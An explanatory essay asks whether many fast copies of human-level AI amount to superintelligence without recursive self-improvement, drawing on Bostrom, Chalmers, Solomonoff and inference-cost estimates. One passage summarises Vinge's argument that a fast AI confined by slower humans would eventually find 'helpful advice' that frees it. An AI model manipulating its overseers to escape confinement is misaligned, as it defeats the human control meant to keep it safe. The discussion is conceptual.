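# Superintelligence through faster and more numerous copies of human-level AI, and whether it requires recursive self-improvement

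## What do human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain. Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system about as capable as one typical person on most cognitive tasks. Two arguments lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the older one, AI takes over the design of AI, and each generation builds a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) takes as the starting point of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the other argument, systems no cleverer than people become superhuman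 by running faster than people think and by working together in very large numbers, without any improvement in their design.

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI system as able as a good human researcher, then runs a million copies of it, each thinking fifty times as fast as a person. Does the laboratory already have a superintelligence, or must the system first redesign itself to become smarter?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects something close to this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a model whose developer reuses the chips that trained it to run millions of instances, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also defines each instance as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, whereas the copies in the example have only the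 advantages of speed and number.

### Where the bar for superintelligence lies

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) informally define artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *From AGI to ASI*. They treat intelligence as a continuum, so any threshold is partly a convention. They define AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already beat people at many tasks while failing at others, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

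Some people in the industry think human-level AI has already arrived. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so in September 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society cites results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The same trained model's performance can therefore depend heavily on the software around it.

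Definitions of superintelligence differ much more. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US senator announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on the day Astra was released. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. They add a second test, whether the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the first test, human-level AI is already superintelligent because it matches human capabilities, so the laboratory has a superintelligence before it makes any copies.

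A higher standard is to outperform any single person at nearly everything. Good defined his "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work.

Genewein and colleagues set a still higher bar, requiring an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field, spending ten years on one problem. The ASI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference, but they set this definition aside, partly because it might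 be far harder to meet.

They place a system that matches human experts at everything, but doesn't exceed them, between AGI and ASI, and say it is arguably a form of superintelligence too. A single copy in the example would already be at this level if it were as skilled in every other field as it is at research.

Whether the laboratory has superintelligence therefore depends on the standard used. Compared with a single person, a copy gains a large advantage from speed alone. A copy that thinks fifty times as fast as the researcher it resembles does about a year of thinking in a week, and would beat that researcher in any timed, purely mental contest. It might still lose to a much cleverer person on a problem that the researcher could not solve in a lifetime.

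The fifty thousand experts in DeepMind's bar, working for ten years, would put in half a million years of work. A million copies running at fifty times human speed do fifty million years of thinking in each calendar year, so they match that amount in under four days. But the bar concerns results, and it is far from obvious that more thinking produces results at anything like that rate. A million copies of one researcher may duplicate each other's work or all share the same blind spot.

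Genewein and colleagues lean towards the view that many fast copies of human-level AI would be enough for superintelligence. They write that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than today, it "seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI. But they also call it an open question how far groups can become superhuman through scale, and for which kinds of problem. The second statement is safer, because their definition of superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, and nobody has shown that large groups can become superhuman across that range.

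### Training, running and copying

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To set the parameters, the developer first trains the model to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, adjusting them slightly after each error. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The developer then freezes the parameters.

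Running the model means using those fixed parameters to do work. A copy is one running instance of the model. Copies share the same parameters and differ only in their tasks and contexts. A copy's context is the material it works from, including instructions, documents and its own earlier reasoning. Running another copy takes more chips and electricity but no further training. This is why Amodei can suppose that the chips used to train a model will later run a whole workforce of copies.

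Because the model's parameters are frozen, a million copies can work for a year and finish with the same parameters they started with. Their findings are in their notes and outputs. These findings change the model only if the developer trains it again, or builds one that keeps learning as it works, as many researchers are now trying to do.

Genewein and colleagues trace most of the advantages of digital minds to the fact that people have a complete description of them in code. Any sufficiently powerful computer can run that code, and faster hardware makes the same system think faster. An operator can also save a system's memory and start new copies from the saved point. For example, if one copy has spent a month learning the accounts of a large company, the operator can duplicate it, memories included, to get a thousand bookkeepers who know those accounts. After the audit, the operator can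 halt and store them, then restart them a year later with nothing lost. No employer can do any of this with a person, who takes decades to educate and can pass on knowledge only through speech, writing and example. Digital systems of the same design can exchange full records of their experience, or even pool the parameter updates that each derives from its own experience.

Running copies of an AI faster speeds up both serial and parallel work, while running more copies speeds up only parallel work. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long proof where every lemma rests on the previous one. Parallel work divides into independent pieces, such as checking a thousand separate proofs. Suppose a task needs 1,000 hours of human thinking. If it is wholly serial, one copy at fifty times human speed finishes in 20 hours, and adding more copies does not shorten that.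 If it splits into a thousand independent one-hour pieces, a thousand copies finish it in an hour at human speed, or in 72 seconds at fifty times human speed. Most research mixes the two, so how much additional copies help depends heavily on the proportions.

### Recursive self-improvement

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly all technologies. For example, smiths have long used iron tools to make better iron tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term much more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

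Whether recursive self-improvement is already under way depends on the definition. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, May 2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement. Under the stricter definition Anthropic itself used a month later, recursive self-improvement was not under way, although Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

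Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Ord uses the term very broadly, and a broad definition is more useful for comparing the two routes. Under this definition, people may still do almost all of the work or none of it, and the loop may speed up sharply or its gains may quickly taper off.

Recursive self-improvement also does not require any program to edit its own code. Suppose some of the laboratory's copies look for a cheaper way to train models, and they propose a change that works when they test it on small models. The laboratory then uses the improved method to train a new model, with people approving each stage. The new model is better at finding such changes, so the laboratory retires the old copies and sets copies of the new model to look for the next one. This completes one cycle of recursive self-improvement, although no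 system has altered itself while running.

Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on particular tasks. A model that gets better at AI research therefore qualifies, but one that gets better only at chemistry does not.

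Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement even more broadly. Besides better code and designs, they count improvement through data. The game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman chess with an unchanged design by learning repeatedly from games it had played against itself. They also count improvement through organisation, where copies specialise, the specialisation frees resources, and the group spends those resources on further growth. On this account, a large workforce of copies that keeps reorganising itself to work better is already improving recursively, even if its parameters never change. Deciding whether superintelligence requires recursive self-improvement therefore means first deciding whether such reorganisation counts. If it does, the copies route nearly always includes some self-improvement, whereas counting only better models keeps the two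 routes clearly separate.

### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four technological pathways from AGI to ASI:

1. Scaling: developers go on adding computing power and data, to train larger models and to run more of them.
2. Paradigm shift: researchers find an architecture or a way of learning that departs sharply from today's large pretrained models.
3. Collectives: many human-level systems, under central direction or through something like a market, form a group that can do what none of its members can.
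4. Recursive improvement: AI speeds up AI research and development, and the better AI that results speeds it up more.

The pathways can all run at once, and progress on one may help the others. Running a million copies involves both scaling, which supplies the chips, and collectives, in which the copies would have to be more capable together than individually. A laboratory with a million copies would have an obvious reason to put many of them to work on AI research. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that human-level systems would come to play a significant part in that research even if they were no better at it than people, because there would be so many of them and they would work so fast. To test whether copies are enough by themselves, a laboratory would have to keep them out of AI research and leave its model unchanged, despite strong competitive pressure to improve it.

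## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A laboratory can run copies of its model faster, and run more of them, without changing the model. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats speed and numbers as separate ways to become superintelligent, and adds a third, thinking better. He calls the three forms speed, collective and quality superintelligence. To qualify as any of the three, a system must greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains.

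### Speed

Bostrom's speed superintelligence has the same abilities as a human mind but works far faster. He has in mind a difference of several orders of magnitude, so copies that think only fifty times as fast as a person do not qualify.

His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to behave like the original. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

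The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup. At ten thousand times human speed, an observer could watch the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new one, read some scientific papers and take a nap before it landed. (A one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which is about an hour and a quarter at that speed, so the nap would have to be short.)

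Bostrom therefore expects a fast mind to prefer digital work, or to handle physical objects with microscopic tools, which can move faster than full-sized limbs. Long-distance communication would also feel slow. Light is about a million times as fast as a jet plane, so to a mind running at a million times human speed, a signal to the far side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight there does for a human passenger. Fast minds that needed to talk often might have to run on computers in the same building.

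In an endnote, Bostrom wonders how long a human-like mind could keep this up. Over thousands of subjective years it might go mad or get stuck in fixed habits of thought, and if its memory were limited, it would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned. AI designers might reduce these problems. A laboratory could also restart a copy with these problems from an earlier saved point, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

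### Numbers and organisation

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Firms, academic fields and countries are collective intelligences in a loose sense, though none is close to superintelligent. Bostrom thinks such groups do best on work that can be split into parts, done in parallel and checked separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants.

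A collective can improve by gaining members, by gaining better members, or by organising its members better. Bostrom says small gains, such as a 50% rise in world population or a new conference format that helps scholars exchange information, wouldn't produce collective superintelligence. His example of a collective that would qualify is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

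The example assumes that more geniuses make more discoveries. Phil Goetz disputed this in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He counted significant advances in four historical lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce.

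Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy discoveries had run out. The field began with a fairly simple experiment that won a Nobel Prize, but within years a publishable result required stacking large, flawless layers and wiring them at exact points.

Goetz's count is weak evidence, because people who compile lists of great advances may choose about the same number from each period, however much science it produced. But either explanation would make MegaEarth less impressive. If organisation is the limit, extra geniuses add little until someone reorganises science, and if easy discoveries run out, a larger population reaches the hard ones sooner.

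Groups also differ in how closely their members are connected. Bostrom suggests that if its members communicate well enough, a collective might gradually become a single large mind, and thus a quality superintelligence. The difference between collective and quality superintelligence is therefore a matter of degree.

### Quality

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is murky because nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so he explains it by comparing people with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex structured language, and all have very limited ability to plan far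 ahead. Bostrom concludes that people owe their achievements largely to specific features of the human brain's architecture. A quality superintelligence would exceed people by at least as much as people exceed elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

He also considers people who lack one specific ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other ways. Their general processing power evidently doesn't make up for the missing ability, which depends on specialised circuitry. Bostrom infers that there may be talents that no human has, and that a mind with no more computing power than a human brain could gain enormously from having them.

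The animal comparison is good evidence that speed and numbers cannot replace every kind of ability, but much weaker evidence that a similar step in ability exists above people. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested that AI research may hit a wall because complexity grows exponentially, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. He suggested this could also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quick access to far more knowledge, but get no further.

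If Bengio is right, AI's remaining advantages would be mainly speed, number of copies and knowledge. But exponentially growing difficulty would limit those advantages too. If each further step towards a solution doubles the work, a million times as much thinking gets only about twenty steps further.

### Other versions of the distinction

Writers had separated speed, numbers and quality long before Bostrom named the three forms. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff expected a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement to come first, followed by one with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Within about ten more years, he expected people to build ten thousand copies of the human-level machine, which together would roughly match the world's computer scientists. He thought at most several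 thousand of those scientists were responsible for the field's advances.

The duplicates would then help to make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers would pay for more duplicates. Solomonoff wrote this loop as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, and equals 1 at the start. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. The community grows by the computing power that this spending buys, while computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, at 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years.

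If each year's spending could buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. Ten times that spending shortens this to under five years, and a tenth of it lengthens it to more than 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still thought a hundredfold growth very likely within the 11 years. All the growth in this model comes from having more machines, not cleverer ones, and it depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

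In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff argued that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. People communicate mostly through words, which convey little information, and they have poor access to each other's unspoken concepts. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive.

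In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics, used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that exceeds humans only in speed. He argued that nobody could safely confine such a mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the masters. Over some years of thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door.

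Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of thought at that speed. He thought "strong superhumanity" would require more than a faster human-level mind, and likewise doubted that speed alone could give a dog human insight. He also thought that large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, which resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

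The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which human-level AI designs faster processors, runs on them and so designs the next ones sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the AI's own thinking time, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on of calendar time. The infinite series adds up to four years, though physical limits would stop the process well before then.

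*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other. An AI might design ever faster chips while remaining no more intelligent than a person. Alternatively, each generation of AI might be more intelligent than the last but think at the same speed, so new generations would keep arriving at the same intervals. A speed explosion is still a feedback loop, because the AI improves the hardware it runs on.

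Chalmers also does not count speed as intelligence. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, and greater speed alone brings a system no closer to that. Bostrom would therefore call a human-level mind running at a million times human speed a superintelligence, but Chalmers would not. Chalmers does accept that emulated brains on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might create a more intelligent system much sooner than people could without them.

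AI researcher Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) divides the path to superintelligence differently, into replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement. Replication produces many copies, which may together form what Ngo calls a "collective AGI". According to *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of his essay, cultural learning affects whether those copies can coordinate well enough to get anything done. In recursive improvement, AI systems improve their own training.

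### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom thinks machines have far more room for improvement than brains, and lists the advantages of digital hardware and software. Most of these advantages contribute mainly to one of his three forms of superintelligence, though he doesn't classify them that way.

| Advantage | Bostrom's comparison | Form it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Faster components | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second; a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion | Speed |
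| Faster internal signals | Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres a second; light travels at 300 million | Speed, and the size of a single mind |
| More components | A brain has just under 100 billion neurons; a computer can fill a warehouse | Numbers, or quality if one mind uses them all |
| Larger working memory | People hold four or five chunks of information at once; machines could hold many more | Quality |
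| Endurance | Brains tire within hours and decay after decades; processors do neither | Speed |
| Copying | Software copies quickly and exactly; a newborn child remembers nothing its parents learned | Numbers |
| Shared goals | Human groups rarely agree fully on a purpose; identical copies could | Numbers |
| Shared memory | People need long training; digital minds could exchange files | Numbers |
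| Editing | Programmers can vary software far more easily than surgeons can vary a brain | Quality |
| New modules | Brains have dedicated circuits for vision; AI could have them for engineering or programming | Quality |

How fast a machine thinks depends on how many steps it must take in sequence, as well as how fast it takes each one. A microprocessor's cycles are ten million times as fast as a neuron's, but the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using huge numbers of them at once. Anything it does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A machine that needed a thousand times as many sequential steps for the same thought would be ten thousand times as fast as a person, and one that needed ten million times as many would be no faster.

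Signal speed also limits how large a single mind can grow. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back within ten milliseconds, a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. The electronic system could therefore have far more components working closely together, though Bengio's doubt about large brains applies to large computers too.

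Shared memory could make a big difference to a group. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. This requires a common format for memories, and he doesn't expect the first brain emulations to have one.

Bostrom notes that his case for machine superiority doesn't need every advantage on the list; one would be enough if it were large enough. Copies alone offer fewer of these advantages. A laboratory that never changes its model can still use faster hardware, more copies and whatever goals and memories the copies can share, but it gives up editing and new modules, the two advantages that would most directly make the model think better.

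### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also includes what it could achieve after developing the technology to create other forms of superintelligence.

He claims that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the other two. Present-day humanity has the same reach if people can eventually build any of the three, but a superintelligence could create the other forms faster than people can create their first one. A speed superintelligence would gain quality this way by building better AI, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense.

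The three forms are harder to rank by direct reach, since an extremely fast mind might outperform one that is only somewhat smarter. Other things being equal, Bostrom expects speed superintelligence to help most with serial work, and collective superintelligence to do best with parallel work or tasks that need many perspectives and skills. He thinks quality superintelligence is, in a vague sense, the most powerful form, because it could solve problems that are in practice beyond the direct reach of the other two.

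To illustrate, he asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The problems he has in mind have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately. They may also require concepts too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. He suggests some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough as examples, and speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are poorly suited to it. He is more confident that a loosely connected group would fail to solve such problems than that a single fast mind would. He says the fast mind could "perhaps" solve some of them.

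In a formal sense, no such problems exist. A Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can in principle carry out any computation. Any of the three forms could simulate one given unlimited memory and time, and so could an average person with enough paper. Bostrom replies that the important question is what a system can do with finite memory in reasonable time. He thinks someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow a Turing machine's rules but presumably could not develop general relativity independently.

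### One fast mind or many slower ones

Grace doubts that collective intelligence belongs alongside speed and quality as a third form. A baker can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. Similarly, an intellect can do the same things faster or do qualitatively better things. Joining a group seems to her to be a way to achieve one of these improvements.

She then compares a group with a single mind that has a comparable advantage in speed. A thousand people would face a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as one person. The group must break its task into pieces that its members can do in parallel, and it generally spends more on communication between them. No member of the group can work as fast as the single mind. It seems to follow that the fast mind can do anything the group can do, at least as well. For example, Grace expects a person at ten times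 normal speed to find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. (The web pages would have to load ten times faster too.)

Organisations can also be slower than their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain, an employee may react at once, but the company as a whole shapes the response only through procedures and incentives that may have taken months or years to develop.

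Grace offers one counterexample to her own argument, which is that members of a group often have different knowledge and approaches, so together they can do much more productive thinking than one person could. But she argues that this isn't a general advantage of groups, because a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. Bostrom, by contrast, counts combining perspectives among a collective's strengths.

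Her reply works if the fast mind can acquire the variety. Speeding up a chemist a thousandfold doesn't supply a lawyer's training, although the chemist would have time to study law. The mind must also remember what it learned from one approach when it tries another, and avoid carrying the same mistaken assumption through all of them. A digital system could avoid some of these problems by loading a different saved specialist for each stage, but it would then be a group whose members run one at a time. However, a thousand identical copies start with no more variety than one fast copy, so the counterexample supports the case for copies much less than the case for a group of people.

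The argument also compares a given increase in speed with the same increase in number, as if both cost a laboratory the same. If copies are much cheaper than speed, the laboratory may instead be choosing between one mind ten times as fast as a person and a group of a million.

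## How fast could human-level AI run, and in how many copies?

A laboratory can add copies of a language model far more cheaply than it can speed one up. The model normally has to finish each token, a short word or part of a longer one, before it can start the next. A single copy therefore reasons serially, at a speed measured in tokens per second.

### What sets the speed of one copy

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each of them. Fetching takes much longer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the specifications of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. The H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes of memory per second and do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading therefore takes 21 milliseconds per token, while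 the arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. One copy on one chip could produce at most 47 tokens per second, and the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators use that idle time by running many copies together in a batch. Once a parameter has reached the processors, the chip can apply it to the next token of every copy. By Erdil's simplest equation, about 300 copies can share each pass through memory before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. With that many copies, the chip produces about 300 tokens in the time it would need for one, so the cost per token falls about 300-fold. Adding more copies slows them all down and doesn't reduce the cost per token any further.

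In practice, copies in a batch slow one another sooner than that. Each copy has its own context, and the chip must reread stored data about that context for every token. If the model is spread over several chips, the chips must also exchange intermediate results for every copy. Both the rereading and the exchange grow with the batch, so an operator who wants fast copies has to put fewer in each batch, and each copy then costs more to run.

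Spreading a model over more chips does speed up the reading, because each chip reads only its own part. But a language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and the chips have to combine their results about four times in each layer before any of them can go on. A model with 80 layers needs 320 of these exchanges, one after another, for every token. Erdil approximates the time per token as:

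time per token = exchanges × 2 μs × (√n − 1) + reading time on one chip ÷ n

Here n is the number of chips and μs stands for microseconds. More chips shrink the second term but enlarge the first, so beyond some number they make the model slower. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per parameter, the fastest setup uses 26 chips and generates 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips, it would generate only about 160. Without these delays, speed could quadruple with each doubling of the cost per token, without limit.

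A model's speed falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this closely, with best times of 4 milliseconds per token for 8 billion parameters and 32 milliseconds for 540 billion.

Faster memory helps less than one might expect. Groq's chips read memory about 24 times as fast as NVIDIA's H100, yet Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the best one on NVIDIA chips. Erdil also compared three generations of NVIDIA chips and found that each new generation raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token, although it halved the number of chips needed.

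Software can avoid some of the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass. The method rejects predictions in a way that gives each output the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that if four in five predictions are accepted, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and adds only 12% to the cost per token.

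### Human-equivalent speed

The leading models of 2026 serve customers at similar speeds. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists 62 tokens per second on its page *Claude Fable 5.1*, or 55 to 69 depending on how much effort the user asks for. It measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71 in one reading and 54 in another. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78 for a leading Chinese model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 53 for Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode that runs at about two and a half times the standard speed.

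Comparing these speeds with human thought requires an assumption about how many tokens per second a person thinks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thinking at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a little over eight per second. By this measure, a copy that produces 53 to 78 tokens per second thinks six to nine times as fast as a person.

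Epoch's second measure is much less favourable to AI. It comes from METR, which gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At 70 tokens per second, a copy produces about 250,000 tokens an hour, so each hour it would do between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of human work.

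The second yardstick is better for predicting how much work gets done, because a copy that writes eight times as fast as a person but needs eight times as many words takes just as long to finish. But its results vary widely between tasks. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would expect from a human translator's thinking time. Copies also read much faster than they write, since a chip can process all the tokens of a document in parallel.

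In the example of the laboratory with a million copies, each copy runs at fifty times human speed, which would require more than 400 tokens per second even by the generous yardstick. If each generation of chips raised speed by 25%, going from 70 tokens per second to that speed would take about eight generations. Shrinking the model could be quicker. If developers could fit the same ability into a model a thirty-sixth of the size, the square-root rule suggests that it would run six times as fast.

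### How many copies a laboratory could run

The number of copies depends on a laboratory's computing power and on how much of it each copy uses:

copies = (operations per second × share in use) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a laboratory has chips that can do 10²¹ operations per second but achieves only 20% of that rate in practice, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for memory. If each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations and each copy produces ten tokens per second, one copy uses 4 × 10¹² operations per second. The laboratory could therefore run 50 million copies, each thinking slightly faster than a person by the 380-word yardstick.

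Real laboratories are already close to this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing power that year went to running models. Half of that total is 870,000 H100s, which together can perform about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations per second on one-byte numbers.

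OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates 100 to 600 billion operations per token, with 5% to 30% of the chips' capacity in use. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose design is public, uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which puts it at the bottom of that range of operations. With 300 billion operations per token, 15% of capacity in use and 70 tokens per second, the formula gives about 12 million copies. Across Epoch's ranges, the result varies from 2 million to 75 million.

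Those 12 million copies would do as much thinking as 100 million people by the 380-word yardstick, but only as much work as 3 to 31 million people by the yardstick based on METR's tasks. For OpenAI's smaller stock of chips in 2025, Epoch calculated about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch stresses that this figure applies only to tasks that current models can do, so OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees.

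A human-level model might also need more computation per token than today's models. Some earlier estimates divided a laboratory's computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. This method gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI in 2025. The brain is weak evidence about what an artificial system needs, since the two work so differently, but nobody can rule out that the first human-level model will need that much computation.

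Holden Karnofsky in 2022 and Jacob Steinhardt in 2023 made early versions of Amodei's point that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a huge workforce of copies. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the largest training runs of early 2027 to take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations and to produce a model that uses 10 trillion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, the same computation would generate 10¹⁵ tokens, or nearly 4 million years of human thinking at 380 words per minute. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps by several times.

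### What memory does to the count

The copy formula accounts only for arithmetic, but each copy also needs memory for its context. Erdil calculates that each token of context takes up about 360 kilobytes in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. A copy with 100,000 tokens of context, or about 150 pages, therefore needs 36 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 compresses this data and needs only about 6 gigabytes for the same context. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold the model's parameters.

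The laboratory in the worked example can perform 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to about a million H100s working with two-byte numbers. That many H100s have 80 petabytes of memory. If 50 million copies shared it equally, each would get 1.6 gigabytes, even if the parameters took up no space. This is enough for about seven pages of context in Mistral's design, or forty in DeepSeek's. If every copy needed 150 pages, the chips could hold about 2 million copies in Mistral's design and 13 million in DeepSeek's.

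An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so it can do this about 41 times per second. When copies run faster than 41 tokens per second, memory bandwidth therefore limits their number before memory size does. At 70 tokens per second, a single Mistral copy with a full 100,000-token context would use three quarters of an H100's bandwidth. OpenAI's 870,000 H100s could then run only about 1.1 million such copies, rather than the 12 million that arithmetic alone allowed. With DeepSeek's design, they could run nearly 7 million. Speculative decoding eases this limit because each reading of the context is then used for several tokens.

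Memory therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor of two to ten in this case, and by more if the copies need longer contexts. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 accept contexts of up to a million tokens. A laboratory could run far more copies that answer short questions than copies that each hold a large project in context.

### Trading copies for speed

Running copies faster can greatly reduce how many fit on the same hardware. On Erdil's figures for GPT-4, which rely on an outside report of its design, 100 H100s can run 213 copies at 61 tokens per second. Reaching the maximum of 106 tokens per second takes 460 H100s for a single copy. Those 460 chips could run about 980 copies at the lower speed, so a 74% increase in speed reduces the number of copies from about 980 to one. If arithmetic were the only limit, doubling the speed would only halve the number of copies, and total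 output would stay the same.

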